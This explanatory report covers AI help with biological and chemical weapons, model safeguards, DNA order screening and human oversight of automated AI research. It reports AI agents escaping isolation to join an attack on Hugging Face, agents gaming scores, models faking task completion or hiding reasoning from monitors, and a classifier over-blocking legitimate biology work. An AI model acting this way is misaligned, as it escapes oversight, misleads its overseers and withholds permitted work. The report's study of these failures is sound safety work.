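AI could probably help some people make biological or chemical weapons, but nobody knows by how much. In the largest public experiment, AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices could complete a core set of laboratory tasks. Models have improved a lot since then, and Anthropic now treats its strongest ones as able to help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. Its safeguards against this also hinder scientists looking for medicines.

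### The same knowledge for medicines and poisons

Much of the knowledge and technology in biology and chemistry is dual-use, meaning people can do both good and harm with it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make its victims' blood pressure crash. Similarly, making a live vaccine means growing the germ that the vaccine protects against. A request for help with such work can look the same whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or someone pretending to be one.

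Several kinds of AI system could contribute to a weapon. Design models propose new molecules or proteins, whereas prediction models such as AlphaFold mostly describe existing ones. Language models explain laboratory work and suggest how to fix problems with it. Automated laboratories carry out the experiments. A system that does only one of these things leaves the rest to the user, so the risk grows as developers connect these systems.

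### A drug-design program turned around

The best-known warning about design models came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that uses them to look for medicines. According to *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022), a Swiss government laboratory invited researchers to consider the security risks of new technologies for a conference. The laboratory works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company had not thought much about these risks before the invitation.

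Drug designers normally use predictions of toxicity to avoid harmful molecules. The company's researchers changed their software to look for harmful molecules instead. In six hours it produced tens of thousands that it predicted would be highly toxic, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI in drug discovery.

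However, the researchers did not make or test any of the molecules. The experiment showed that a program built to avoid toxic molecules can search for them just as easily, but it did not show how many of the program's predictions were right or whether anyone could have made the substances.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because the world already has enough chemical weapons without AI. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a shortage of toxic molecules was holding attackers back. It is less reassuring about governments, which can employ chemists to develop something new. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs.

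### A trial with 153 novices

Another worry is that language models could give an untrained person the skills of a trained one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by recruiting 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. In the summer of 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working on five tasks that represented the general skills needed to produce a virus, without being taught how to do them.

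The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the participants with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main measure.

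The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to measure the effect precisely. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to succeed, which would have made a difference much easier to detect. At the success rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

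Some of the other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group succeeded more often at four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, which 69% of the AI group managed, compared with 55% of the others. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

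The models had already scored higher than experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. But novices may not know what to ask or how to recognize a wrong answer, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

### Does the result still apply?

Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a good estimate of the worst case. The strongest models of late 2026 can complete far longer tasks than the models in the trial could. METR's pilot on AI research found a large gap between two models released only months apart. If the same were true in biology, a trial from 2025 would be badly out of date.

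The reasons participants struggled leave it unclear how much more newer models would help. On one task, the models often gave wrong answers to technical questions, and newer models probably make fewer of those mistakes. Better answers help someone less if they lack practical skill, although people may also have become better at getting useful help from AI.

The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways. The laboratory was already set up and stocked, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them. It also didn't test people with scientific training, who might get more out of a model because they can ask better questions and spot its errors. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but much weaker evidence about what a trained team could do with a model from late 2026.

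### When agents run the laboratory

Automated laboratories could reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The person making the request doesn't need to know how to carry out the experiments.

AutoDNA still depends on experts. People built the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, fixed some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals. As Turner points out, the study does not show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work, or measure how much it would help them.

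AutoDNA tests the instructions for its instruments in a simulation before running an experiment. The simulation can catch mistakes such as measuring before the sample is in place, but a harmful experiment with correct instructions would pass. Turner wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments for misuse, control who can request them and record who approved them. One of AutoDNA's creators agrees that the laboratory would need a security plan, with steps that a person must authorize and a way to pause experiments.

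Screening experiments in this way is easier while there are few automated laboratories and experts run them all. It would be much harder if these laboratories became as easy to rent as computing power is now.

### How Anthropic judges its models

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons.

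Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had plenty of resources. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, also fell short of the higher threshold, "with some uncertainty".

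These judgments don't contradict the novice trial. They concern newer models, and treating a model as having reached a threshold is partly a precaution, since a company that waits for proof may act too late. Anthropic also relies on different evidence, much of it from experts who try to get useful help from the model and then assess what it gave them. These experts may notice abilities that a novice would never find, but they are few, their opinions are subjective, and they cannot test how well a real attacker would carry out a plan.

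In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. A test of one model provides limited evidence about the next, and Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an update to the threshold's definition among recent changes to the company's safety policy, so judgments made before and after the update may not be strictly comparable.

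Wrongly judging a model to be below the higher threshold would matter less if the model already had strong safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, with biological safeguards even though it thought the model was below that threshold.

### Blocking requests

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Only approved people and organizations can use Mythos directly.

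Fable's main safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for requests and answers involving dangerous biology. When it finds one, it passes the request to a less capable Claude model. Making the classifier stricter means it misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones.

Even an accurate classifier mostly blocks legitimate users, because harmless requests far outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one in 100,000 biology requests is malicious, and the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one it stops.

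When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests. On the first day, Rob Patro, who develops software for genetics research, asked Fable to translate one of his programs, which measures how active genes are, into a different programming language. *Fable is not a useful model* (Patro, 2026) reports that Fable immediately rejected the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Earlier Opus models had helped him with similar rewrites, so he still had AI help available, but the block kept him from using the best model for a job that was purely programming.

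In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. The improvement was mostly in everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic acknowledged that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". In November, Turner found the newer version impressive but warned that anyone doing real biology with it would probably hit a guardrail (*Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, 2026).

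These restrictions apply to the field where Anthropic's chief executive expects AI to do the most good. If the strongest models could speed up medical research several times over, keeping them from most biologists would delay treatments. The harm from this delay is hard to see because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited.

### Letting some researchers in

Anthropic checks who users are through its Life Sciences Verification Program and gives approved professionals versions of Claude with looser restrictions on biology. It is also working with the US government on a program that lets life scientists use Mythos-class models, and the first participants have enrolled.

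Checking users' identities lets a company allow work that it could not safely allow for everyone. But it takes time, and it may favor well-known institutions over small laboratories and researchers in poorer countries. An approved user could still have bad intentions, or someone could steal their account.

Classifiers and access programs work only while the company controls the model. If a developer releases a model for anyone to download, users can run it without either. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data could still offer some protection after release, but the same material may be useful for medicine, and an agent with a search tool might find some of what was left out. Companies have published little about how much they filter. Anthropic, for example, describes filtering the training data for Sonnet 5.5 only in general terms.

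### Screening DNA orders

Another safeguard, screening DNA orders, works regardless of which AI model someone used. Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. These companies can compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous germs or toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening adds a check between a biological design on a computer and the physical material, but it does nothing about chemical weapons.

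Many suppliers began screening voluntarily. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software that a government agency has tested, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the policy, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorized. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

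The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and both chambers have bipartisan bills that would do this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter from June that supports the idea. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA.

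American rules could also affect other countries. Hopkins notes in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) that the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures. If foreign suppliers have to screen orders to sell in the United States, they may start screening everywhere, even without an international agreement.

Screening DNA orders should hinder researchers less than blocking an AI model does, because most orders have nothing to do with dangerous germs. Keeping that burden low is one of the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests, while buying DNA stays cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

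AI could make those tests harder to pass, because a design model can propose sequences that do not closely resemble anything on a list. NTI therefore wants the government to test screening software against AI-designed sequences too. Google DeepMind has developed a prototype, SynthID Bio, that hides a mark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* presents it as a way to give DNA suppliers more confidence in what they ship. A mark could help a supplier trace a design to a tool with good safeguards, but the supplier could learn little from a missing mark unless most design tools added one.

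## Can people supervise AI systems that do AI research?

People can supervise much of this work today, but they have already missed serious warning signs, and one of their best tools is getting weaker. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on another company, and OpenAI did not notice for over a week. AI companies hope AI can do part of the safety research too. Experiments have gone well when a program could score the results, but some of the most important questions have no such score.

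### How an error can carry forward

An error in AI research can end up in the next model, which then helps to build the one after it, whereas an error in a drug study does not change the laboratory's equipment.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example in which the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. The habit grew over several generations of models, and no drop in test scores pointed to a cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* explains that the training for a "Nerdy" personality had accidentally rewarded such metaphors. That personality produced only 2.5% of responses but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

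An unwanted aim in an AI system could be much harder to spot than an obvious quirk. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments suggesting that a language model can pass its intentions on to another model that learns from its output, even after researchers remove every example of the first model acting on those intentions.

Companies test each new model before they rely on it, but AI increasingly helps with the testing. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which each generation of agents provides the evidence that the next one is safe. If each assessment had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right would be about 60%.

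People also have less time to check what agents do. OpenAI's agents already run for more hours than its researchers work. In AI research, as in other sciences, agents can produce results faster than anyone can read them.

### Where people can step in

Suppose a company wants its next model to deceive users less often and has AI agents do the research. People choose the goal and decide which of the agents' ideas deserve a larger experiment. OpenAI says its staff also decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

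The next chance to catch mistakes is when someone reviews the agents' code, but Bowkis and colleagues describe one that a reviewer might miss. An agent writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of an aim, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The code works, but a model that sees the file name can detect that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not look for it.

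Large training runs are easier to control because they are expensive and there are few of them. A manager can refuse to approve one until smaller runs have gone well. But some problems appear only in more capable models, so the smaller runs may not reveal them.

Finally, the company tests the trained model before using it. In an automated audit, one model invents a situation that might lead the new model to misbehave, and another judges how the new model responds. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* that this is the best measure available but "very imperfect".

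Bowkis and colleagues expect people to supervise agents less closely as the agents improve, and eventually to act much like a funding body judging the results of a grant. People could also let the research run and interrupt it only when they see a problem. This would avoid slowing the research down, but it works only if they notice the problem in time.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found a way to post messages to one another, got onto the internet and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

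The agents were mainly looking for answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some tried riskier and riskier methods. A few refused to join in. One hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorized, then went ahead when another agent told it to.

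Training may be part of the cause. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training had then reinforced it. The goblins were also an unwanted habit that a reward had strengthened.

An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack only after a security alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyze only July 7 to 13, which leaves out the signs missed in May.

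OpenAI already had software that checks agents' reasoning for misbehavior, but it was not running it on these tests. The company later ran the current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Much of the failure therefore lay in where OpenAI used the software and in who received the early warnings.

### The pause, and where the computing went

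On July 20 OpenAI shut down the service that runs agents' code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the pause affected only some of the company's training. In late August OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

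OpenAI now requires its monitoring software to run whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools during training or testing. The most serious alerts go straight to staff, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. During training, the company is also rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

A second set of restrictions cut compute for the restricted models but barely reduced the total, which matters for any attempt to slow AI research down. On August 7, early evidence that the new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities led OpenAI to confine work on it to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the fall. These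 figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by about 2%.

OpenAI's explanation is that researchers moved some of their work to other models. One week of data isn't enough to confirm this, but staff reported it too, and leaving chips idle is expensive. Restricting one model may therefore make work on that model safer without slowing the company's research much. Slowing research overall would also require limits on how the company uses the freed compute.

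### Having AI do the safety research

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend. If AI speeds up making models more capable while people still do alignment research at their old pace, alignment will fall behind. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that automating alignment research is extremely important, especially if nobody can arrange a long pause in AI development.

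People could leave the problem of aligning a superintelligence to an AI system that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are. Leike considers building such a system a much easier goal than solving the problem directly, because researchers can still read and understand the work of a system at their own level. Leike reports that during 2025 Claude took over most of the reading of test transcripts for Anthropic's alignment research and learned to run standard experiments mostly on its own.

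### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to train models that understand more than they do. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, a weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one. The aim was for the student to learn what the teacher was trying to convey without copying its mistakes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

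(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

For example, suppose the teacher scores 60 and the student could score 80 by learning from correct answers. If the student scores 65 by learning from the teacher, it has recovered 5 of the 20 points, or 25% of the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, sharing their results, and recovered 97%. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost of the agents' work at about $18,000. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though still almost three times as well as the two people.

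The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47% on code, and the second-best made results on code worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full-scale training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance.

Some agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They worked out hidden answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and checking which one raised their score. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so the student learned nothing from the teacher. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but the experiment was small, it had one clear score, and people were looking closely.

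### Ten faults to fix

A second experiment, in August, was closer to what companies do before they release a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents fix ten known faults in small models, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault. They proposed training methods, tested each for about half an hour on one GPU, and built on the best.

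Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five tests, so an agent could not succeed by ignoring one of them. A method that closed 90% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and none of it on another has a geometric mean of zero, although its ordinary average is 45%. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid one test for each fault from the agents.

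The agents closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Their top methods also improved results on the hidden test for all ten faults, and the gains held up on larger models.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers worked on, after about six hours on average. But the researchers got a single attempt without feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, so the agents had an advantage even if their ideas were no better. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison. They also found that starting agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

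Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, then tried to fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The measurements covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

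The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training on other tasks. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to failures that researchers already understand well.

### Would anyone recognize good alignment research?

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the most important parts of alignment research have no reliable score. Nobody can safely put a very powerful model in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the powerful model. AI agents could get this judgment wrong and convince people that a dangerous model is safe, without trying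 to deceive anyone.

Training can make such errors harder to find, which is a worry for tasks where nobody can check the answer. If people reward research that looks right to them, agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that people notice. Today's models still make many errors that are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases.

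Similar models may also share blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption that makes them miss the danger, the chance that all ten miss it is slightly over 10%, about a hundred times higher.

A reader commenting on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself partly because separate groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one model, or a few closely related ones, loses that protection. Using models from several companies might help, but perhaps less than hoped, since Claude and Gemini ranked papers almost identically in Ravideshik and Kejriwal's test of AI reviewers.

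In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose a bad idea. Physicists believed for decades in the aether, a substance that light waves supposedly traveled through, before they gave it up. With alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous system. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers who want more capable models can measure success in revenue and try again after a failure, so capabilities research may be easier to automate.

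Carlsmith agrees that some alignment research is like philosophy, where people can do little except think about whether an argument is right. But much alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people are fairly good at judging. Carlsmith proposes automating the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using the results to find better ways to check the rest. For instance, agents could run a huge number of experiments on whether models that are honest about easy questions are also honest about hard ones. Companies also have a commercial reason to find better ways to check AI's output, because they need to do so in many other fields.

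The 2026 experiments are good evidence for the first step of this plan, but there is much less evidence for the second. Leike writes that Anthropic's research on supervising more capable models focused for much of 2025 on hard, loosely defined tasks and made little progress on them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a direct test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI's help. This would give at least a rough idea of how many errors get through.

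### What monitors can see now

Companies monitor their agents mainly through the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. A second model reads this reasoning and flags anything suspicious. In the August experiment, such a monitor found cheating in 39 of about 1,600 records. In most of those 39, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

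In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their own chain of thought, and some can complete complicated tasks without writing one, so a monitor can judge only what they do.

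Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model instead of the text it produces, offers another source of evidence. Anthropic has used such methods to estimate how much a model's good behavior depends on detecting that it is being tested. Leike also reports that the company found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 especially likely to detect tests. After Anthropic removed the data, the finished model detected tests much less often and behaved better.

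This helps with one worry about testing, but it does not measure alignment as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues include signals from inside a model among the substitutes that someone still has to interpret.

Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress, and writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. Yet he thinks the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to build defenses. Kahn calls this argument circular because it proposes countering the dangers of powerful AI by building more powerful AI.

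## What rules and outside checks apply to automated AI research?

AI companies mostly write their own rules for automated AI research, decide for themselves when they have crossed a threshold, and control much of what outsiders can publish about this research. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-driven progress, but its policy did not require it to slow down. California makes large developers assess the dangers of models they use only internally. Neither California nor the European Union limits how much of its research a company may automate.

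### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework with capability thresholds for automated AI research. The table uses Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
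| Anthropic | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or automation helps to double the pace of progress | Security research, logging of AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Stronger security | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
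| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a written safety case before large-scale use, even inside the company | Internal governance bodies |
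| Google DeepMind, automation | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with still stronger security | Internal governance bodies |

Anthropic's threshold is met at twice the old pace, while OpenAI's Critical level requires about five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI's framework has the toughest consequence, but a fourfold speedup would not trigger it unless the company also had a superhuman research agent. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its staff have to decide what "substantially" means.

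Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses an example to define a doubling in the pace of progress. If a normal year brings 3 times the compute and 3 times better methods, the combined gain is 9 times. A year at double the pace would bring a gain of 81 times (9 × 9), as much as two normal years. The pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

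Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on its risk reports. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects most of the board, while a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

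### Anthropic's threshold through 2026

In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like.

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The old policy had committed the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model was safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as explaining that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

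In its first risk report, also from February, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. In May, METR called the evidence inadequate. Some of it came from a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The report also overlooked that research could speed up a great deal before AI did all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests.

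Anthropic kept adjusting its definition of the threshold. In April it clarified that the threshold refers to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity. In July it ruled out cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. For example, if progress would have halved without AI, and AI restores it to the old pace, then AI has doubled the pace but the threshold has not been met. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. It also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

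The next risk report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report disclosed Model 2, a model that Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release. The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2.

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was a factor of just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

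METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. A gap of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of this kind, so the public wording was more reassuring than the data justified.

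METR also estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, and Cotra concluded from this that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks in securities filings. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
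- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. This version also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, judging by its general pace and by the progress it expected from future models, not by the performance of current ones. It also dropped a line saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

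A day before the last filing, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

Basing the decision on expected progress makes sense, because an acceleration shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it is done. But it also makes the decision harder to check. The filing does not identify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not publish them.

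### What the decision changed

The decision had little immediate effect that outsiders could see. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. It updated its policy page on December 2, but the July version was still in force (Anthropic, 2026).

Months before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it had begun some of the work that the threshold calls for. It had launched its ambitious security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic compared the system with outsiders' findings in its bug bounty programs and declared its goal for the system complete on October 6, a month before the announcement.

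The planned measures also include what Anthropic calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behavior by people or models. The reason given in the November filing is that the company "may lose visibility" into some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work.

The policy contains two commitments to delay development, but both depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a model past the threshold. The other applies if it has strong evidence that every rival that will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety, and it requires Anthropic to match them. A company knows little about its rivals' unreleased models, so it could rarely show that either condition is met. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider a pause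 in other circumstances.

Outside review is required when a risk report covers a model past the threshold and leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. But this rule applies to individual models, and Anthropic's November decision was about its overall pace. Anthropic could therefore argue that it has met the threshold without having any model that triggers the rule. In its list of planned measures, Anthropic does promise outside review of its progress on them, so the distinction may matter less.

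### What outside assessors can see

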